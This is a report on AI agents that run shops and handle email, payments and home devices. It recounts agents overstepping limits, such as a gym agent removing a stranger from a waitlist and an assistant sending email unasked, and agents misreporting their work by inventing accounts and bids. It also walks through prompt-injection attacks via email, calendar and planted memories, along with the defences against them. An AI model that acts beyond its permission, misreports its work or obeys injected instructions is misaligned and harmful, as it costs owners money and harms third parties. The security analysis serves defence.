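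Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, opened with an AI agent called Luna in charge. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a company credit card and a $100,000 limit. Luna chose the stock, designed the interior and hired two people, and the founders helped with the lease and permits. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find a worker at the last minute.

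Later scheduling errors closed the shop for three days, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them for sale. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that the shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. Rent alone is $7,500 a month.

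The agent, Luna, predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the agent decided in August to fire an employee. The news site SFGate described a September visit that found no customers and a shop losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The founders had said from the start that they expected no profit. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Luna's forecast came true, though one visit is weaker evidence than financial accounts would be.

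The second business is a café in Stockholm, run by a Gemini-based agent called Mona. The agent set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had taken just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its $21,000 budget. Part of the spending was on setup.

The café's main problem was stock. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports orders of 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and days with too much bread or none. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that the agent repeats orders because its context window is limited, so old orders drop out of the text the model reads. If she is right, the harness could fix part of the problem by supplying a current stock list with every call.

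Memory doesn't explain every mistake, however. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. A record of the kitchen's equipment might have prevented this mistake, but a better record of past orders wouldn't have.

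### Actions that nobody requested

In August 2026 an Australian asked OpenClaw to book him into popular morning classes at his gym. ABC News, which broke the story, called him Andrew. The agent found a flaw that let it book well beyond the permitted period. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to messages quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent replied that it had tested the system on the person in first place, and the test had removed that person from the list.

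An AI agent removed a stranger from a gym waitlist and couldn't put the person back. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's software never checked whether a cancelled booking belonged to the user who cancelled it. The software was clearly at fault too, but the missing check didn't give the agent permission to cancel someone else's booking.

The next day, Australia's national cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published a notice classifying the case as specification gaming, in which a system achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention (ASD, 2026). That description fits the early bookings well. The removal looks more like a careless experiment, since Andrew had asked what was possible and the agent found out by acting on a real person's booking. Removing one person also left Andrew third,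 so it didn't achieve what he had asked about.

Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that ABC published messages from the chat. These messages are good evidence of what the agent told Andrew, but the claim that it removed someone rests largely on the agent's own statement. ASD's notice repeats the ABC report and doesn't mention an inquiry of its own. Andrew is head of AI at a technology company, according to Men's Fitness, so he probably understood the tool better than most users, yet he didn't expect this.

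The evidence about Instinct, a personal assistant in private testing, is thinner. In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, said Instinct had sent a harmless email from her account without asking her, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. She disconnected her email. Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. That reply fits what Stanton described but doesn't confirm the details, and the database lists only one report of the incident.

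A second user, Claire Vo, said that Instinct summarized her emails three hours after she disconnected it from Google. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes this as continued access to inboxes. The AI Incident Database gives a more careful and convincing explanation, which is that Instinct had kept copies for later searching and that the last stored email reportedly predated the disconnection. On this account, the disconnection worked, but Vo had reason to think it would also stop Instinct from using her old mail.

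The gym and Instinct reports don't mention an attacker, and neither do the banks' accounts of agents that phoned call centres unprompted. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a common pattern across such cases and the intrusions by agents under test, in which people set the objective and the agents improvised the means. These incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them, because harmless bookings don't make the news and nobody has published how many bookings or emails such agents handled without trouble.

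### Competence, wishes and honest reports

An agent can fail in three separate ways. It may be unable to do the work, it may do something the user wouldn't want, or it may give a false account of what it did. People often describe all three as failures of reliability.

| Case | Ability to do the work | Respect for people's wishes | Truthful reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Poor: lost money | Pleased customers at the owner's expense | Poor: invented an account and meetings |
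| Stockholm café | Good at setting up, poor at stock control | No clear breach reported | No clear evidence |
| Opus 5 in simulation | High among models tested | Pursued the stated goal at others' expense | Invented supplier bids |
| Gym booking | High | Poor: removed a stranger | Told the user about the removal |
| Instinct email | Apparently adequate | Poor: didn't ask first | No clear evidence |

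Greater ability would probably have helped the café, but it made the harm at the gym possible, because a less capable agent would have told Andrew that the class was full. People know about the removal only because the gym agent's message was frank. If training that reduced unwanted actions also made agents less forthcoming, recorded incidents could fall while real ones continued.

Reports can also mislead without being false. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of a shop-running agent, says that revenue was growing after thirteen days. The shop could still have been losing a lot of money, since revenue can rise while a shop spends more than it takes in. An owner would need the bank statement as well as the agent's summary. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) goes further, saying that Luna lied about its actions in the store,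 but this too is an AI-generated summary and weak evidence on its own.

### Why a benchmark on one surface isn't enough

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of email tasks, 90% of browser tasks and 90% of dispatch tasks. If a job needs one of each and the failures are independent, the agent completes about 73% of jobs. It completes 90% if its failures on all three surfaces fall in the same jobs, and 70% if no job has more than one failure. You can't calculate the overall rate from the three scores alone.

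The 73% figure also leaves out handovers between surfaces. The agent has to carry the right address from a web page into the dispatch software, and notice if the address has changed in the meantime. If two handovers each succeed 95% of the time, the overall success rate falls from 73% to about 66%. An error may look trivial where it begins, because a wrong address in the agent's notes does no harm until it reaches a surface that can send a van there.

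A high rank on one kind of task doesn't guarantee success on another. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 tied for first on a coding index but completed 43.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, which it describes as a test of business workflows. That was the best result of any model in the comparison.

A scoring program that checked only whether Andrew had a place in his class would have given the gym agent full marks. To catch the removal, it would have to compare the whole booking system before and after the run, including other people's bookings. Most benchmarks can also reset everything after a bad run, but the gym agent couldn't put the name it had removed back on the list.

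A better test would repeat the same job many times on connected surfaces, let small errors carry over from one day to the next, and count unwanted changes and false reports separately from completed tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes a study with some of these features. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks making both ordinary and hostile requests to agents that had lasting memory, email, chat and command-line access. The study documents eleven cases, including destructive commands and runaway use of computing resources. It selected these cases to show kinds of failure, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would fail at a normal day's work.

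## What can an attacker do when the surfaces are joined?

The gym agent removed a stranger from a waiting list even though nobody was trying to misuse it. An attacker can exploit the same kind of access, often without a password, because agents read text that strangers write.

Anyone who learns the address can email the wholesaler's alarm mailbox, but only a few people can log in to its dispatch software. The agent has credentials for both. A thief who wants a van full of frozen fish can therefore email the mailbox instead of attacking the dispatch software.

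1. The thief sends an email that resembles an alarm and includes an instruction to redirect the van.
2. The email wakes the agent, and the harness copies the text into the model's context.
3. The model reads the owner's instructions and the stranger's email on the same call. Developers train models to give the owner priority, but a model can still mistake the stranger's instruction for one it should follow.
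4. The model proposes a new address for the van.
5. The harness attaches the dispatch token and sends the command.
6. The dispatch software sees a genuine token and changes the address.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker hides the instruction in an email, document or calendar invitation that the system will read later. The attacker can't make the agent do more than its credentials allow. For example, an email can't make the cold store's agent restart the compressor, because the agent's controller key is read-only.

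The attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. A false report that the destination has lost power could lead the agent to redirect the van, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would not flag the report.

An attacker who wants to fool a widely sold agent can open an account, try hundreds of messages on it and then send the best one to thousands of other customers. A human clerk can also read mail and redirect vans, and fraudsters fooled clerks with false invoices long before agents existed, but an attacker can't practise on a particular clerk first.

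### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy, a software architect, described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that rented out computing time, let customers use a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write there.

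The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found that it could write in that directory, and let it overwrite the bills.

The compiler had the right to change that file even though the customer didn't. It had separate authority from Tymshare and from the customer, and no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. An agent has the same problem when its owner supplies a payment key and a stranger supplies the reason to pay. The bank sees the owner's key and can't tell that the reason for the payment came from an email.

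Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the permission. Connecting a new surface to an agent can have the same effect. If an agent can only write summaries, a deceptive email can do little more than spoil a summary. Once the owner connects a bank account, the same email can cost the owner money, even though nobody has changed the code that reads mail. A security review that examines the mailbox and the bank account separately will miss this risk.

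Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. Under that system, the customer would have needed to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the customer didn't have. Capabilities would help less with an agent, because an agent that holds them for both the mailbox and the bank still has to decide when to use each one, and a deceptive email influences that decision.

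*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) lists confused-deputy attacks among the threats that appear once an agent can use tools. At least one such attack has already caused damage outside a laboratory. Krebs on Security (2026) relays the security firm grith.ai's account of an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, and anyone could start it by submitting a report. On 28 January 2026, an attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a software package.

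The bug report gave the attacker a way in, but the attacker still had to exploit several ordinary security holes to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update put a copy of OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

### Counting the routes

Suppose an agent can both read and act on each of $n$ surfaces. Text on any one of them could steer an action on any of the other $n-1$, so the number of directed routes between surfaces is

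$$n(n-1)$$

Each direction counts as a separate route, so email to bank and bank to email are two routes. Four surfaces have 12 routes between them, and eight have 56. Connecting one more surface to an agent that already has $n$ adds $2n$ routes, so the eighth surface adds 14.

The cold store's agent has five surfaces, which would give 20 routes if it could read and act on all of them. It can read the alarm mailbox and the building controller but not act on them. It can both read and act on the repair firm's website, the payment account and the dispatch software, which leaves 12 routes. An outsider can most easily place text in the mailbox, where three routes start, or on the website, where two start. An attacker without inside access would probably start with one of these five.

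The formula counts possible routes and doesn't measure risk. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is to succeed on each route and how much harm it would do. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance of a successful attack from surface $i$ to surface $j$ in a given month, and $L_{ij}$ is the resulting loss, the expected monthly loss is

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} L_{ij}$$

Suppose an agent has 56 routes, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 each month. Its expected loss is less than six cents a month. An agent with only one route, to a bank login like the one in the earlier example, is far riskier because its expected loss is $20 a month.

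The count also omits attacks within one surface, such as an email that makes an agent forward other emails. Designers can still use the formula as a reminder to check every pair of surfaces when they add a new one.

### From stolen data to payments and machines

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. The attacker can put instructions in the content the agent reads, telling it to send out the private data. This attack fails if any of the three conditions is missing.

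A mailbox meets the first two conditions by itself, because it contains private emails and accepts emails from strangers. A web browser can meet the third even if the agent never fills in a form, because a web address can contain stolen text, which the site's owner receives when the agent opens the address. An agent that reads mail therefore meets all three conditions once it is given a browser, even if the browser was added only to look up opening hours.

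These conditions change when an agent can make payments or control an actuator, because untrusted text and the power to act are then enough for an attack. An attacker who wants money, for example, doesn't need to read any private data, and blocking outgoing messages won't help if the agent can still make the payment.

In its Agents Rule of Two, Meta advises developers to let an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally". The third property covers making a bank transfer or operating a door lock as well as sending an email.

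The rule works only if the developer classifies each surface sensibly. An agent that reads strangers' mail and makes payments has all three properties, because a bank account is a sensitive system, but a developer who thinks only of private data may count two and approve the design. Even without access to anything sensitive, an agent that reads untrusted text could post an attacker's lies under its owner's name.

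A thief in another country can profit from a payment, but opening a window mainly helps someone who can reach the house. Most attacks on ordinary households would therefore probably aim at money or data, though a saboteur or a violent former partner might be more interested in the heating or the locks.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that text in a calendar can lead to a physical action. They studied three Google assistants based on Gemini: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. They ran all the experiments on their own accounts and devices.

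In the typical attack, the researchers sent a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar program passed the titles to the main model. When the user replied to Gemini's answer, the model carried out the hidden instructions through another program, such as the one for home devices.

Google had tried to prevent this by letting only the main model start another program and by keeping each program's working text private. But each program's output went to the main model, and the calendar's output contained the attacker's words. The attacker got around the restriction by delaying the action until the user's next reply.

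| Outcome | Where the text was | What Gemini acted on | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the apartment's windows | Calendar | Home devices | Critical |
| Switching on the boiler | Calendar | Home devices | High |
| Streaming live video of the user | Calendar or email | Zoom app | Critical |
| Sending out the subject of an email | Email | Web browser | Critical |
| Sending out the titles of six meetings | Calendar | Web browser | Very high |
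| Deleting an appointment | Calendar | Calendar | Medium |

The study covers 14 scenarios but describes only 11 as experiments the researchers ran. They relied on an earlier demonstration of planted memories, and argued from their other results that phishing and a self-spreading email worm would also work.

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. Their own list puts 10 of the 14 in that range, which is 71%. To rate each threat, they combined the worst harm it could do with a likelihood score from 0 to 3, using a method adapted from car security. The score is an average of six marks, including the attacker's equipment, expertise and preparation time. A typical attack needs only a laptop, a computing graduate's skills, the victim's email address and less than a day's work, and a user who asks an everyday question. Its score is

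$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5,$$

and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". This score shows how easily someone could attempt the attack, not how often it would work in repeated trials. The harm ratings involve judgement too. Opening the windows rates as critical partly because somebody could then photograph the resident.

The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter checks on web links and better detection of hidden instructions. Google says it then reran the original attacks and many variations, and its defences withstood them. In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", which seems to understate experiments that operated real windows and a real boiler.

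Nassi and colleagues estimated that a good set of defences would lower every threat to medium risk or below, but they didn't test this with new attacks on the repaired system. Google has since written that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and then stop working on it. The study is good evidence that text in a calendar can affect a household device, but it used assistants from early 2025, so it doesn't show how vulnerable Gemini is now.

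In these experiments, the attack took effect only after the user asked about events. Nassi and colleagues warn that if an assistant processes incoming messages automatically, an attack could work without any action by the user. Agents that check mail on a schedule already process messages automatically. OpenClaw's heartbeat, for example, can start a turn while the agent's owner is asleep.

### Planted memories

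A hidden instruction normally has no effect after the conversation that contains it ends. But an agent with persistent state may save the instruction, or a false claim, and act on it weeks later on another surface.

Suppose a fraudster emails the cold store's agent in March to say that the repair firm has a new bank account. The agent saves the account number in its notes. In June a freezer fails, the harness retrieves the note, and the agent pays the call-out fee to the fraudster. The payment key works only for repair bills, but this payment looks like one, so the restriction won't help unless it also limits which account can be paid.

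This kind of attack is hard to notice because neither half looks dangerous. In March the agent only saves a contact detail, and in June it makes a routine payment with no suspicious email in its context. Restarting the agent doesn't help because the harness reloads the notes, and deleting the email doesn't remove the copied number. Unless the harness recorded where the note came from, the model may treat the number as something the agent had already checked.

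*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes the same path in general terms, in which hostile content arrives through an outside tool, persists in memory and later causes an unauthorized action. Zhang and colleagues add that such dormant threats can get past filters that check each step as it happens. Before the calendar study, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown in practice that hidden instructions could plant false entries in the long-term memory of Gemini's web app.

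A false memory can do more damage as the owner connects more surfaces, because deliveries, payments and messages all draw on the same notes.

### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark and defences were used. An agent might resist almost every attack in an old public test because its developers trained it on similar examples, then fail against an attacker who studies its defences and adapts. The rate may also refer to one attempt or to many, which can make a very large difference.

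If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and the attempts are independent, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If attempts are independent, a defence that stops 99% of them will fail at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a hundred copies of one failed email may all fail for the same reason. But an attacker can vary the wording, and sending another email takes almost no effort.

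Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies on agent security, looking more closely at 22 experimental studies with public code or data and at 11 benchmarks. The experiments focused mostly on single agents and less on persistent threats and attacks that unfold over a long period. They measured success in such different ways that they are difficult to compare, and few tested defences against attackers who adapt. Better tests may exist outside the selected studies.

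Meta has published some results for Muse, a 2026 agent with its defences switched on. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, the company paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, out of more than 630 reports from outside researchers. In one finding, which earned $90,000, a malicious web page imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool and got the agent to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. The harness normally labels text that comes from a tool, so a page that can forge this label may make an outsider's text look like the system's.

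Meta says its detectors now recognize the original trick and 100 variations. But Meta already knew about those variations, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would catch what a new attacker tries. Meta's disclosure includes no independent check of the result and no figure for how often the detectors block harmless pages. The 64 valid findings don't give a success rate either, because the number of attempts the researchers made isn't public.

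In another $90,000 finding, specially formatted text got past a filter meant to keep Muse's agent from seeing one-time passcodes in emails. An agent that can read these codes may let an attacker reach accounts that the owner never connected to it, so a mailbox can be dangerous even if its owner keeps nothing valuable in it.

### Taking over the agent itself

An attacker who uses prompt injection has to mislead the model, which may refuse. Someone who steals the agent's credentials or takes control of the harness can skip this step.

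Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found OpenClaw control pages that anyone on the internet could open. OpenClaw's Gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the exposure came from faulty configuration. According to Krebs on Security, such a page let an outsider read the complete configuration file, including every credential the agent used. A quick search turned up hundreds of exposed servers, but it doesn't show how many of them criminals used.

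O'Reilly said an intruder could read months of private messages from every connected service, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and send data out through the agent's usual connections. This traffic would look normal. The intruder could also filter or rewrite what the owner saw, so the agent's reports would not help the owner discover the theft. Without the agent, an attacker might have to break into each service separately.

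Muse had a comparable flaw. According to eWEEK, a login check trusted any request with a certain label, which a program on the same machine was supposed to add. When Meta's engineers moved the system, a second program began adding the label to requests from outside. About four months before the public release, a researcher used this to reach conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta's staff used for tests. Meta fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $300,000. As with Hardy's compiler, a sound check became unsafe when somebody changed the system around it.

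Patrick Wardle, founder of the Objective-See Foundation, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app on 21 September 2026, after the launch. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) explains that the attacker first needed malicious software running under the user's account on the Mac. That software could then change an undocumented setting to make Muse send its dictation traffic to the attacker, including the token that controls the agent.

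The flaw didn't endanger every Muse user, because an attacker first needed malicious software on the user's Mac. That is already a serious problem, but the flaw extended the attacker's reach beyond that computer. With the captured session, Wardle obtained the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and made the phone scan for nearby Bluetooth devices. The software on the Mac needed no special operating-system permission to do this. Meta removed the setting within a day. Columbus also reports that companies' security teams lack a central view of what Muse can access, which would make it hard for them to decide which accounts to secure after a theft like this.

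In November the security firm NebuSec described a longer attack. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that the researchers got Muse to export a malicious web page as a document. A flaw in the browser Muse used for this let them run their own code inside the agent's restricted environment. They then used a weakness in Sentinel, the program that checks outgoing requests, to extract conversations and stored memories. They could also change those memories directly, without getting the model to save anything.

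NebuSec then broke out of the restricted environment and took full control of the user's virtual machine, including the compartment with the real credentials. Muse's separation of agent and passwords therefore protected the passwords from a misled model, but not from an attacker who could compromise the machine's operating system. Meta had repaired the flaws before NebuSec published them, and TechRadar found no reports of criminals using them. The researchers didn't get from one user's machine to another's. An attacker who repeated the attack would have had to get each victim's agent to process the page, but would then have had access to every account the victim had connected.

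## How can the agent's authority be limited before it acts?

An owner can't rely on the model to refuse every bad instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that one of the company's models is still susceptible to adaptive prompt injection when it works as an agent. The owner therefore needs limits that hold even after someone has misled the model.

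Five such limits can apply to a command from the cold store's agent before a machine carries it out. The agent's credential has to permit the command, and caps restrict its size and how often the agent can send it. A sequence rule checks the command against the agent's earlier actions. A person may have to approve it, and an interlock at the machine can still stop it.

### Narrow credentials that expire

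The wholesaler could issue a payment key that works only for repair bills, only for two firms it already deals with and only until eight in the morning. The payment service enforces these conditions, so they hold whatever the model proposes. An expiry time also limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. A one-hour key is usable for at most an hour, compared with up to 2,160 hours for a 90-day key.

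Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, receives a token for a single session, while the user's own credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. Permissions for Meta's agent, Muse, can expire too. Muse is meant to ignore password-reset links in a connected mailbox, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026).

A narrow credential can still be misused within its scope, which may be wider than it looks. Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, which included Anthropic's own service. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic then added a relay program that passes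 only requests carrying the session's own token.

An agent's permission screen may also not match what the agent can access. In September 2026 Jason Aten, a writer for Inc., said that Meta's Muse agent had used his private messages without permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, he found the app copying his Mac's message database although he hadn't given it full disk access. Meta disputes his claim, according to IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern*. One disputed case isn't much evidence about Muse in general, but it's a good reason to check permissions in the computer's own settings as well as in the agent's.

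Narrow keys take work to set up, and they stall jobs. If the repair firm sends its final bill at nine, after the agent's key expires, the agent can't pay it until someone renews the key. People in the field don't regard the problem as solved. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas for work, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents and could gain from that recommendation.

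### Spending and rate caps

A cap of €150 per payment stops the agent from buying a new freezer, but it doesn't stop twenty payments of €150 in one night. The wholesaler also needs a cap on the total. With a daily cap $C$ and a fault that nobody notices for $d$ days, the most the agent can spend is

$$L_{\max} = C \times d$$

A cap of €300 a day allows a loss of €9,000 in 30 days. Adding a monthly cap of €1,000 would reduce the possible loss to €1,000, or up to €2,000 if the 30 days span two calendar months. A payment mandate can set a cap for a single purchase, but the payment service has to keep the running total. A total kept in the agent's own notes will fail if two sub-agents each read that €150 remains and both spend it.

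Rate caps similarly limit other actions, such as emails per hour or changes to the van's destination per night. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends budgets and stopping conditions partly because an agent can otherwise keep calling tools without end. Neither kind of cap stops a single harmful action that falls within its limit, such as sending a van full of fish to the wrong address.

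Spending caps cause the most trouble in an emergency. If a freezer needs a €900 part at three in the morning and the agent's daily limit is €300, the agent has to wake someone to approve the purchase or let the stock thaw.

### Rules on sequences of actions

Reading a customer file can be harmless, and so can sending an email, but reading the file and then emailing its contents to a stranger is a leak. Ordinary permissions can't separate these cases because they cover one action at a time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose checking each action against the agent's earlier steps. They write a rule $j$ as a function

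$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including details such as its owner and registered purpose. $P_i$ is the path, or the $i$ steps the agent has completed so far in this task. $s^*$ is the action it proposes next. $\Sigma$ is a record shared by all the organization's agents, which might include the fact that one of them has read confidential data. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

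Suppose the cold store's agent is allowed to read email from unknown senders and to pay invoices. The wholesaler adds a rule that returns 1 if the agent proposes a payment, the path contains an email from an unknown sender, and the manager hasn't approved that payment. Otherwise it returns 0.

| Path so far | Proposed action | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repair firm's bill in the accounts system | Pay €120 | 0 | The payment goes through |
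| Read an email from an unknown sender | Write a summary for the manager | 0 | The agent writes the summary |
| Read an email from an unknown sender | Pay €120 | 1 | The rule blocks the payment |
| Read the same email, then received the manager's approval | Pay €120 | 0 | The payment goes through |

The agent has the same permissions in all four rows. The proposed payment is the same in the first and third rows, and only the history differs. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never pay because of an email", might make the third case rarer, but nothing would stop the payment if the model proposed it anyway.

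Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of several rules into one score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

Depending on the score, a separate program, the policy engine, allows the action, pauses the task, or blocks the action and ends the task. During a pause, the engine can ask a person for approval or give the agent a hint about the rule. A drawback of combining many rules is that the engine might stop an action that no single rule would have stopped. For example, ten rules that each return 0.05 give a total of about 0.40.

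The payment rule would miss the fraud with planted memories, because the path that leads to the June payment contains no email. To catch it, the harness would have to save the note's origin with the note, and the rule would have to treat a note from an unknown email as it treats the email itself. A forged sender address or a hijacked supplier account would also get past the rule. An agent that can write and run its own code could bypass the rule too, if that code contacted the bank without going through the engine.

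The rule also holds up legitimate payments, because a new supplier's first invoice comes from an unknown sender and somebody has to approve it. If the agent handled all its mail as one long task, one advertisement from an unknown sender would block every later payment. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have stopped. They also advise stopping all actions if the engine fails, which protects the bank account but could prevent the agent from responding to a warm freezer.

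Kaptein and Khan's paper includes no experiments, and both work for Kyvvu, the company whose product is the example implementation. The product's scores currently rank seriousness rather than measure real probabilities. This limitation hardly matters for simple yes-or-no rules like the one above, and Kaptein and Khan expect most of the rules organizations need to be of this kind.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

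A sequence rule blocks a bad step after the model has proposed it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to stop untrusted text from influencing the choice of steps. If the manager asks the agent to pay a bill that the repair firm has emailed, for example, CaMeL is meant to keep the text of the email from changing which steps the agent takes. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 idea of using one model to choose the steps and another to read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on one of CaMeL's successors, describes the parts.

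1. A planning model reads the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and pays.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and the account number.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and carries the labels along when the program combines values.
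4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's policies.

If the email also contains an order to send out the customer list, the program has no step for sending it. The attacker can still try to change a value, such as the account number. The policies are meant to prevent this, and one could refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email instead of the supplier register.

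Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that earlier tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, found CaMeL much more secure than filtering tools or marking untrusted text, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. In their own tests, they ran 949 attacks against each of five models in a version of AgentDojo where several agents share the work.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
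|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The low figure for Flash Lite may reflect weakness more than resistance, since without any attack it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

The loss of usefulness was larger on another benchmark, with 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate there by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the two strongest models. One reason is that the planning model has to write its program before anyone has seen the data, so it can't adjust when a web page or database is different from what was expected. When a stranger's email triggers the agent, there is also no new request from the owner to plan from, so the wholesaler would have to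 write instructions in advance for each kind of message.

For the two strongest models, CaMeL reduced attack success by at most 1.5 points in one benchmark and completed work by 13.4 points in the other. These figures may understate CaMeL's value because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero attack success rate doesn't show that it resists attackers who adapt, and that attacks in large adaptive tests have succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on the model having seen a similar attack in training. That protection seems worth the lost work for an agent that can make payments or unlock doors, but probably not for one that only writes summaries.

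*CaMeLoT* builds on this design with temporal logic, a formal language for describing order and time, as in "an approval comes before every payment". CaMeL checks its policies when the program calls a tool. CaMeLoT also checks the program before it runs, and covers requirements that something must eventually happen, such as the driver getting the new address.

### Splitting authority among several agents

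The wholesaler could give the mailbox to one agent and the payment key to another. An attacker who misleads the mail agent then can't make payments directly. But the mail agent has to tell the payment agent about bills, and its messages can include the attacker's words.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinator and two helpers, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One helper read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither that helper nor the coordinator changed its plan. The coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the second helper, which handled Slack and email. The second helper treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so it sent both the Slack message and the email.

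All the attacks that still succeeded when every agent used CaMeL worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that hierarchies of agents have this weakness in general. If any tool returns untrusted text, and an agent can use one tool's output in its next request, there is a request that will carry the text into another agent's instructions.

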